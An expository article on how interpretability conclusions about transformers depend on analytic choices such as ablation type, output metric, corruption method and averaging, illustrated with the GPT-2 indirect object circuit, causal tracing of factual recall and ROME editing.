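# How interpretability conclusions depend on the choice of summary statistic

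## How a measurement inside a network becomes one number

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every value it computes, but the values are unlabelled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation, therefore change values inside the network and observe what happens to the output. A study of this kind can produce millions of measurements, but researchers usually report a single number, such as the share of a behaviour that a few components account for.

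That figure is a summary statistic. In interpretability, it depends on the intervention the researcher made, how they compared outputs, and how they averaged the results. Another researcher could often have made each of these choices differently with equally good reasons, and in a number of well-studied cases that would have changed the conclusion.

### The network and the running example

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each one. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Finally,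 the network converts the residual stream into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that the field usually studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

The best-known analysis of the indirect object task is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). In this task, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues attributed this to a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has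 occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" lower that name's logit, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the ordinary name movers.

Wang and colleagues disabled the heads outside the circuit and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. This figure, which later researchers have disputed, measures faithfulness, or how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. To compute it, Wang and colleagues had to choose a unit, an intervention, a way to compare outputs and a way to average over prompts.

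### The unit

Wang and colleagues used a head at a particular token position as their unit. Other researchers use whole layers, single neurons (individual coordinates inside an MLP), or edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to one later component. The choice affects what an experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that changing a head's output alters the input of everything downstream, whereas changing an edge alters only what one component receives. The choice also affects how many units there are to test. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, compared with 156 heads and MLPs.

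Neurons look like a natural unit, but many are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. A survey by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mentions a neuron active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction, that is, a combination of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a separate, smaller network that takes an activation vector $z$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

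$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(zW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{z} = hW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $h$ has many more entries than $z$. Training minimises $\lVert z-\hat{z}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, active on some inputs and inactive on the rest, and researchers hope that latents are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept. The researcher sets $\alpha$, and a higher value makes the latents sparser but the reconstruction worse. The latents therefore depend on an analytic choice made before anyone uses them to measure anything. Judging the quality of the dictionary requires its own statistic, either reconstruction error or loss recovered (how much of the language model's predictive performance remains when $\hat{z}$ replaces $z$).

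### The intervention

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means overwriting its activation to remove the information it carries. Here $A(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$, and $M(x; A \leftarrow a)$ is the model's output when $a$ replaces that activation. Li and Janson (2024) give the common variants of ablation in essentially this form in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

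| Ablation | Ablated model | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $M(x; A \leftarrow 0)$ | zeros |
| Mean | $M(x; A \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ | the average over a set of prompts |
| Resample | $M(x; A \leftarrow A(x'))$ | the value on another prompt $x'$ |

Zero ablation is the simplest kind, but zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant too. The method is still used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges that zero is arbitrary but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with mean ablation.

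Mean ablation deletes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what they have in common, so the choice of reference prompts determines which information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the task's sentences but with three unrelated names. In the task's own sentences a name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit needs to detect.

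Replacing an activation can also do harm beyond removing information. Li and Janson call this extra harm spoofing: the new value misleads later components, for instance by making them respond as if the prompt were a different one. Zeros, an average and a value from a randomly drawn prompt are all independent of the current prompt, so each removes everything the component had to contribute about it. If one of these replacements reduces the model's performance more than another, the difference cannot come from lost information. Li and Janson therefore searched for the constant that does the least damage, and they call replacing the activation with it optimal ablation. On the indirect object task, the damage from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation, so by this argument most of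 the damage from the usual ablations is spoofing.

Ablation starts from an intact run and breaks something. Activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, can go either way. In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and stores its activations, runs it on a corrupted prompt, and then repeats the corrupted run with one clean activation put back. If "Paris" returns, the component matters. The corrupted prompt can be a similar one about another landmark. It can also be the clean prompt with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the key tokens,

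$$e' = e + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu),$$

where Zhang and Nanda set $\nu$ at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Noise needs no second prompt, but it feeds the model inputs unlike anything in its training.

The result of a patching experiment depends on the direction of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of an output that requires two components, A and B. Restoring A in a corrupted run doesn't recover the output, because B is still corrupted, but breaking A in a clean run destroys it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A recovers the output and breaking A has no effect. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small roughly fit this second case, so an experiment that only breaks components will underestimate the importance of the heads they stand in for.

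### The comparison of outputs

An intervention shifts some fifty thousand logits, and the researcher has to say how big the shift is. Three measures dominate. With $r$ for the right token, $r'$ for a chosen wrong one and $P_{clean}$ for the distribution in the undisturbed run, they are:

- logit difference: $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$
- probability: $P(r) = e^{\mathrm{logit}(r)} / \sum_t e^{\mathrm{logit}(t)}$
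- KL divergence: $D_{KL}(P_{clean} \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_t P_{clean}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{clean}(t)}{P(t)}$

Logit difference measures only how much the model prefers one answer over another. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change it, so it suits the question of how the model picks between Mary and John. It can mislead in corrupted runs, where the model typically favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model weakens that preference and so improves the logit difference.

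Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. Probability also can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corruption had already cut the right name's probability to 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. Using probability, they missed one of the two negative name movers, but they found both using logit difference and KL divergence. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run, so it registers every departure, including many that have nothing to do with the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trust logit difference most where the measures conflict.

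A raw difference becomes a percentage only relative to something. The full model's mean logit difference on the indirect object task is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, hence 3.10/3.56, or 87%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also subtract the score of the empty circuit, that is, of the model with every component ablated:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

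Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $N$ the full network. If the empty circuit had a logit difference of 1, the same 3.10 would correspond to 82%.

### The averaging

These steps yield one number per prompt, and the last step combines those into one overall number. The result depends on whether the averaging or the dividing comes first. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives the Wang circuit a substantially higher score.

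Averaging also assumes that the model processes the prompts in a similar way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for a single task activate distinct circuits, and so searches for a circuit separately for each template. An average over templates could describe a mixture of circuits that the model doesn't use on any of them.

When the result is a circuit rather than a score, the researcher averages each edge's effect over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 small and found that an effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With that much spread, a slightly different sample of prompts changes which edges are kept.

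The Jaccard overlap of two circuits, treated as sets, is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. Two circuits of 200 edges each with 100 in common score 100/300, or one third. Rank correlation measures the similarity of two orderings, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

### What changes, and why

Sometimes changing the statistic changes a score without changing the conclusion about the model. GPT-2 small scores 99.3% on the indirect object task when measured by how often it ranks the right name above the wrong one, and 49% when measured by the average probability it gives the right name.

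A changed ranking has more serious consequences, because it affects which components researchers study first. Li and Janson ranked GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs by their importance to the task. They compared the rankings from optimal ablation and zero ablation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, a form of resampling in which the other prompt is the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation but only 0.590 for zero ablation.

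The most serious case is when the conclusion itself changes. Mahale ran thousands of defensible analyses of the indirect object task. Of the two most common conclusions, one was that the behaviour occurs in the early layers and the other was that it occurs in the late layers.

Disagreements of any size can have different causes, one of which is sampling noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one unchanged autoencoder five times with new random seeds, and the standard deviation of one benchmark score was 23% of its mean. Using more seeds or more prompts reduces this noise.

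They will not reconcile two statistics that measure different things. Mueller and colleagues found researchers using "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs the task and for how closely it matches the full model, including the model's faults. A negative name mover counts against a circuit under the first definition but belongs in it under the second. Both numbers can be right, and the remedy is to state what each one measures.

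Finally, a statistic may not measure what people think it measures. Autointerpretability scores rate how well a language model's written explanation of a latent predicts when that latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that these scores were in many settings similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. Repeating the measurement would not reveal this problem because, as Chanin observes, an arbitrary function of the latents would pass a test of repeatability if it stayed the same each time.

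## Where a language model recalls a fact

GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, should continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To do this, it has to connect the name with the city somewhere in its 48 layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued that the MLPs of the middle layers make this connection while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. The claim specifies a kind of component, a depth and a token position, and some of these have held up better than others when other researchers changed the measurement.

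### Tracing a fact through the network

The claim rests on causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the input with noise. Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, which usually made the model answer incorrectly. They then restored one activation at a time from the run without noise and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

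With $o$ for the right answer, $P_*$ for probability in the corrupted run and $h$ for the restored activation, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a drop of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token recovered at most 8.7 of those points, at layer 15 (counting from 0).

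The residual stream mixes the outputs of attention and MLPs, so they next restored only one or the other. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at once, from four below a given layer to five above it, and plotted the result at that layer. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring ten attention layers 1.6. They then restored the residual stream but froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers lost its effect when they froze the MLPs, but not when they froze attention instead.

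They also checked whether the result depended on the form of the corruption, though they tested only other kinds of noise. The pattern held with uniform noise, with noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and with noise that also covered the token after the subject. Noise of one standard deviation did too little damage for them to measure anything.

### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

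Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a comparable one, so the model's input was always an ordinary sentence. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and used each prompt in a pair as the corrupted version of the other. For both kinds of corruption, they restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time.

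The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, close to the peak in the 2022 study, but no peak stood out there under swaps, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the noise peak was 2 to 5 times as high as the swap peak. The disparity was similar in GPT-2 large.

One possible explanation is that noise damages more than the model's knowledge of the subject, an extra harm that Li and Janson call spoofing. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this on the indirect object task. On clean prompts, the name movers in GPT-2 small put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they attended in the same way with the two names' roles exchanged, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name fully recovered the model's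 preference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise had evidently damaged more than the information those heads carry.

A swap removes less than noise does. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji are both landmarks in cities, so anything the middle MLPs contribute about landmarks in general is the same in both runs, and restoring it changes nothing. If part of recalling a fact is working out what sort of thing the subject is, noise would reveal that part but swaps would not.

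Zhang and Nanda say they do not consider the noise results illusory or overly inflated. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, swaps gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. They are more doubtful in their recommendations, where they say that noise could conceivably produce illusory results and that they prefer swaps wherever a suitable replacement exists. Their experiment does not settle whether facts are located in the middle layers, but it shows that the evidence for a peak there depends heavily on how one corrupts the subject.

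### Windows of layers

Restoring adjacent layers together also raises the peak. To measure this, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP separately and added up the effects over the same layers. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers jointly gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Restoring single MLPs gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

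They offer two possible reasons. Restoring a window of layers may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them, or several MLPs may together compute something that none computes alone. Either way, the effect comes from restoring the layers as a group. A peak that Meng and colleagues plotted at layer 17 came from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network's depth.

### Why probability and logit difference disagree

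The claim about token position depends on the output measure. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at each token, five layers at a time, and summed the effects over all layers. They divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens, so a ratio above 1 means the last token had the larger total effect.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
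|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under swaps, the last token is far ahead by probability but only slightly ahead by logit difference. Under noise, it falls behind by logit difference. The ratios use totals over all layers, so they give no information about depth. Swaps flattened the peak across layers, but they make the last token look more important than noise does.

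A small example shows how probability can widen a gap between two components. Suppose "Paris" (right) and "Rome" (wrong) are the only possible answers. Then the probability of "Paris" depends only on the logit difference:

$$P(\text{Paris}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{LD}}}$$

Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4. Restoring component A adds 3, restoring B adds 2, and restoring C, which hurts performance, subtracts 2.

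| Restored | Logit difference | Change | Probability of "Paris" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −4 | | 0.018 | |
| A | −1 | +3 | 0.269 | +0.251 |
| B | −2 | +2 | 0.119 | +0.101 |
| A and B | +1 | +5 | 0.731 | +0.713 |
| C | −6 | −2 | 0.002 | −0.016 |

Measured by logit difference, restoring A has 1.5 times the effect of restoring B. Measured by probability, it has 2.5 times the effect, because A brings the model closer to a tie between the answers, where the probability curve is steepest. Restoring both together raises the probability by 0.713, about twice the sum of their separate gains, even though their effects on the logit difference add. Some of the advantage of windows over sums could therefore come from the shape of the curve rather than from interaction between layers. The curve can't explain the whole advantage, since Zhang and Nanda found that windows typically exceed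 sums by at least 20% across their combinations of measures, corruptions and window sizes.

C moves the logits as much as B does, but its effect on probability is less than a sixth as large. The corrupted model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.018, so C could lower it by at most that amount. A researcher who kept only components that changed the probability by more than 0.05 in either direction would report A and B and miss C.

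Accuracy is an even cruder measure. In this example, A and B each score zero on their own, because neither raises the logit difference above zero, but together they get a perfect score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing measures can hide real contributors, or give all the credit to whichever one happens to move the model past the threshold.

Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite problem by exaggerating effects. In the arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda tried an earlier research group's measure, which includes the change in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. Swaps made that probability tiny, which made the peaks extreme. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, avoids a normalised measure in its patching experiments because such a measure exaggerates small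 logit changes where the model has already suppressed the right token. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), on multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities on the grounds that they provide complementary information.

### The same choices on the indirect object task

Harmful components are missed in practice, too. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 indirect object sentences, restored the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9.

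| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
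| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Only four heads appear in all six rows. The head missing from the second row, 11.10, is the negative name mover that is not detectable with probability, for the same reason as component C. Its effect was −0.022, just short of the cut-off of about −0.027. When the researchers replaced all three name mentions with unrelated names, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005. Neither negative name mover was then detectable with probability, though both were still detectable with logit difference.

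Head 0.10 is a worse case, because noise reverses its apparent role. Wang and colleagues had found that it helps with the task by attending from the second mention of a name to the first and signalling the repetition. Under noise, the head appears harmful when measured by probability or KL divergence, and logit difference also shows a smaller negative effect. Zhang and Nanda inspected the head's attention and found that the noise had largely removed this pattern. The head is in the first layer, so it takes the noised embeddings directly as input. Under swaps, it did not stand out on any measure.

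The results also depended on which words were corrupted. With the previous corruption, none of the six combinations found the name movers 9.6 and 10.0. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, five of the six combinations found all three name movers, but none found the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Each corruption removes different information, and patching finds the heads that process the information removed.

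### Editing a fact as a test of where it is

Meng and colleagues had a second line of evidence. If a middle MLP stores a fact, a researcher should be able to change the fact by changing that MLP's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory. It takes an activation $k_*$ that represents the subject and returns a value that represents what the model knows about it. ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, say that the Space Needle is in Paris, and then changes the matrix so that

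$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*, \qquad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

where $C$ describes how activations normally vary and $\Lambda$ is a vector that makes the equation hold. The update disturbs other stored associations as little as possible. The edited models gave the new answer to reworded prompts too and mostly left other subjects alone, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle MLPs store facts.

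Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether edits work best where tracing places the fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows. Many had their largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then edited each fact at various layers and scored the result by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability they achieved:

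$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{edited}(o_{new}) - P_{original}(o_{new})}{1 - P_{original}(o_{new})}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how easily the fact could be changed by editing that layer was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. It should be positive if tracing finds where a fact is stored. A regression on the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

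Inserting a falsehood may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the answer it had produced under noise. The variant most similar to tracing was fact forcing, in which they trained the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt. Across all these problems and four editing methods, the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points of explained variance. That maximum came from fact forcing with fine-tuning of five layers, where explained variance rose from 63.4% to 66.6%.

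ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer must therefore mostly reflect the failure of edits at the last layer, and there was little variation left for tracing to predict. This makes the headline regression less impressive than it looks, but the result also holds for the paraphrase score, which measures whether the edit carries over to rewordings. For that score, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and tracing still added just 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with windows of ten layers, and with a localisation method that zeroes activations instead of adding noise.

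They interpret tracing as showing where the model carries information about a fact during a run, and editing as showing where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit at one layer might override what the model accumulates at others, so a layer could be a good place to write a fact even if the model hadn't stored it there. They add that tracing still helped reveal the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

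This is a fair defence of tracing, and the regressions don't show that the tracing results are wrong. But if the two questions are different, a successful edit no longer confirms that the edited layer stores the fact, so the original claim loses its second source of evidence.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. A toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first value does not affect the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output. Patching from another input $x'$ along the direction that combines the first two values equally uses the difference in the first value to change the second to $(x'-x)/2$. The output then becomes exactly $x'$. The patch appears to have found where the network carries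 its input, even though it left the third value unchanged.

Similarly, in GPT-2 small, patching one well-chosen direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the logit difference on the indirect object task by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. The same work connects this result to factual editing, since rank-one edits like ROME's can exist in an MLP layer whether or not the layer recalls the fact. That would explain why edits succeed in so many layers.

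Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used truthfulness to test whether a successful edit shows where a model stores something. From the 1,024 attention heads of a 7-billion-parameter model, they selected the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit worked much better on these heads than on random sets of 16. When they searched for the best possible edit at each location, the selected heads lost their advantage in the truthfulness and informativeness of the model's answers. Random heads often did as well, and the results were close to those from fine-tuning the whole model. Editing a single head was enough for five of 24 heads drawn at random. Truthfulness in attention heads is very different from a fact in MLPs, such as where the Space Needle is, but inferring location from a successful edit involves the same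 reasoning in both cases.

### Whether the claim holds in newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated noise tracing on 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, the early MLPs at the last subject token again had large effects, although early attention also contributed in GPT-2 large. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers were prominent, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter version they had larger effects than the MLPs.

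The Qwen result changed when Choe and colleagues changed the intervention. They first restored the residual stream while keeping selected layers in their corrupted state. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping the most influential MLP layers corrupted removed 83.6% of the tracing effect, while doing the same to the most influential attention layers removed only 8.3%. Qwen looks much like GPT on this test. They then zeroed the output of attention or MLPs over five adjacent layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions still related to the subject. Early attention mattered again in Qwen, and it also mattered in LLaMA-3.2-3B, where tracing had pointed to MLPs. They trust the zeroing experiment more because information can flow around a single blocked attention layer. But zeroing has its own problems, and the disagreement makes it hard to say which component recalls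 facts in Qwen.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token in both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attention was only a secondary contributor in Qwen. They divided each fact's effect by the probability the noise had removed, whereas Choe and colleagues used raw differences. The site also appeared, with a weaker and more spread-out peak, in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. A gradient-based method and an experiment that disabled MLPs supported the same location. Park and Jo then edited facts at different positions and depths. In the diffusion models, editing at the last subject token worked best, but the best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose layers by trial.

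The layer where recall happens is also hard to identify in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones and send each token to a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traced facts in two such models, Qwen3 and Mixtral. In Mixtral, layer 19 had the largest effect on the facts used for the search, but layer 21 had a slightly larger effect on new facts (0.496 versus 0.457). The study therefore describes a band of middle layers rather than a single layer.

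Most of the models tested since 2022 show the same token position and the same importance of MLPs. The peak in the middle layers has weaker support, because Choe et al. and Park and Jo both traced facts with noise, and neither study shows whether the peak still appears when the subject is replaced with another landmark instead.

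## How faithful is the best-known language model circuit

Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can do most of the indirect object task on their own. Their main evidence was a faithfulness score of 87%. Miller and colleagues remeasured the circuit with seemingly minor changes to the procedure, and some of these changes produced scores above 100% or below zero.

### Computing the 87%

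Wang and colleagues first ran the full model on the task's sentences, which they generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They then ran the task again with every attention head outside the circuit disabled. They treated each head at each token position as a separate unit, so a head that detects repeated names stayed active only at the second mention of the repeated name. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's units.

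They replaced each disabled unit's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed this average separately for each template, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another. Miller and colleagues report that each average covered only about seven sentences. With these replacements, the circuit kept 3.10 of the full model's mean logit difference of 3.56, which gives the 87%.

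The procedure leaves all 12 MLPs running, although they are not part of the circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore describes the performance of the 26 heads together with all 12 MLPs.

A high score also doesn't identify a unique circuit. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its mean logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they proposed. They preferred the larger circuit because it stayed closer to the full model when they removed the same heads from both, a property they call completeness. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the larger circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09.

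In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván give a toy example in which the faithfulness score can be a poor guide to which nodes belong in a circuit. One node does a task perfectly, and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The first node is perfectly faithful alone or with both of the others, but fails completely with only one of them.

### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe a test of this kind in terms of six choices. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model (into layers, heads, neurons or learned features) and whether to intervene on nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output. They choose a replacement value and whether to treat all token positions alike or specify positions for each part of the circuit. They also choose whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything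 outside it.

The result to expect from a faithful circuit depends on which components researchers change and whether they ablate or restore them. Researchers test faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run, which should leave the behaviour intact, or by copying the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run, which should bring the behaviour back. The second test is less strict because information from the clean prompt can also travel along edges that the circuit does not include.

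Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies. The table gives the choices each study made when it tested its circuit or component.

| Subject of the study | Parts | Component | Replacement value | Token positions | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | heads, neurons | node | from clean run | all | repair with circuit |
| Factual recall in GPT | layers | node | from clean run | specific | repair with circuit |
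| Indirect objects | heads | node | mean | specific | ablate the rest |
| Automatic circuit discovery | heads, MLPs | edge | from corrupted run | all | ablate the rest |
| Docstrings | heads | node | from clean run | all | repair with circuit |
| Greater-than comparisons | heads, MLPs | path | from corrupted run | all | ablate the rest |
| Sports players | heads, MLPs | path | from corrupted run | specific | ablate the rest |

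No two rows are the same. The indirect object and docstring studies each made different choices for finding the circuit and for testing it. Even recording the choices is difficult. In a blog post about their paper, Miller and colleagues describe the sports study as using mean ablation rather than values from a corrupted run.

### What each change did to the score

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. A head that stays active sends its output to every later component, including those the circuit does not connect it to. For instance, the heads that copy information from one token to the next could still send their output directly to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%.

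That higher score means the circuit is less faithful, because it differs from the full model's preference by about 50 points, compared with 13 in the original test. Miller and colleagues consider the result concerning because ablating edges at the specified positions comes closest to testing the circuit as its discoverers described it.

Miller and colleagues next replaced the averages with activations from single three-name sentences. This resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes. With mean ablation, the score rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences, and about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect an oversight in the code. The public implementation divides the requested number of sentences among the templates, so a request for 100 would give each of the 15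 templates fewer than seven. Wang and colleagues ran different code, but the public implementation may have inherited the problem from theirs.

Their explanation for the rise is that an average over a few sentences still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, and that a larger sample averages these traces out. If so, resampling and sample size probably affect the result for the same reason, since an average over one sentence is a resampled activation.

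Resampling isn't always the harsher test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained to have few connections, reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation. But the circuits found with activation patching were unsatisfying on inspection, and mean ablation led to more complete ones.

Two other changes consistently affected the indirect object circuit's score. Ablating at all token positions, regardless of which positions the circuit specifies, lowered it. The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when it came second. The 87% figure is an average over both orders.

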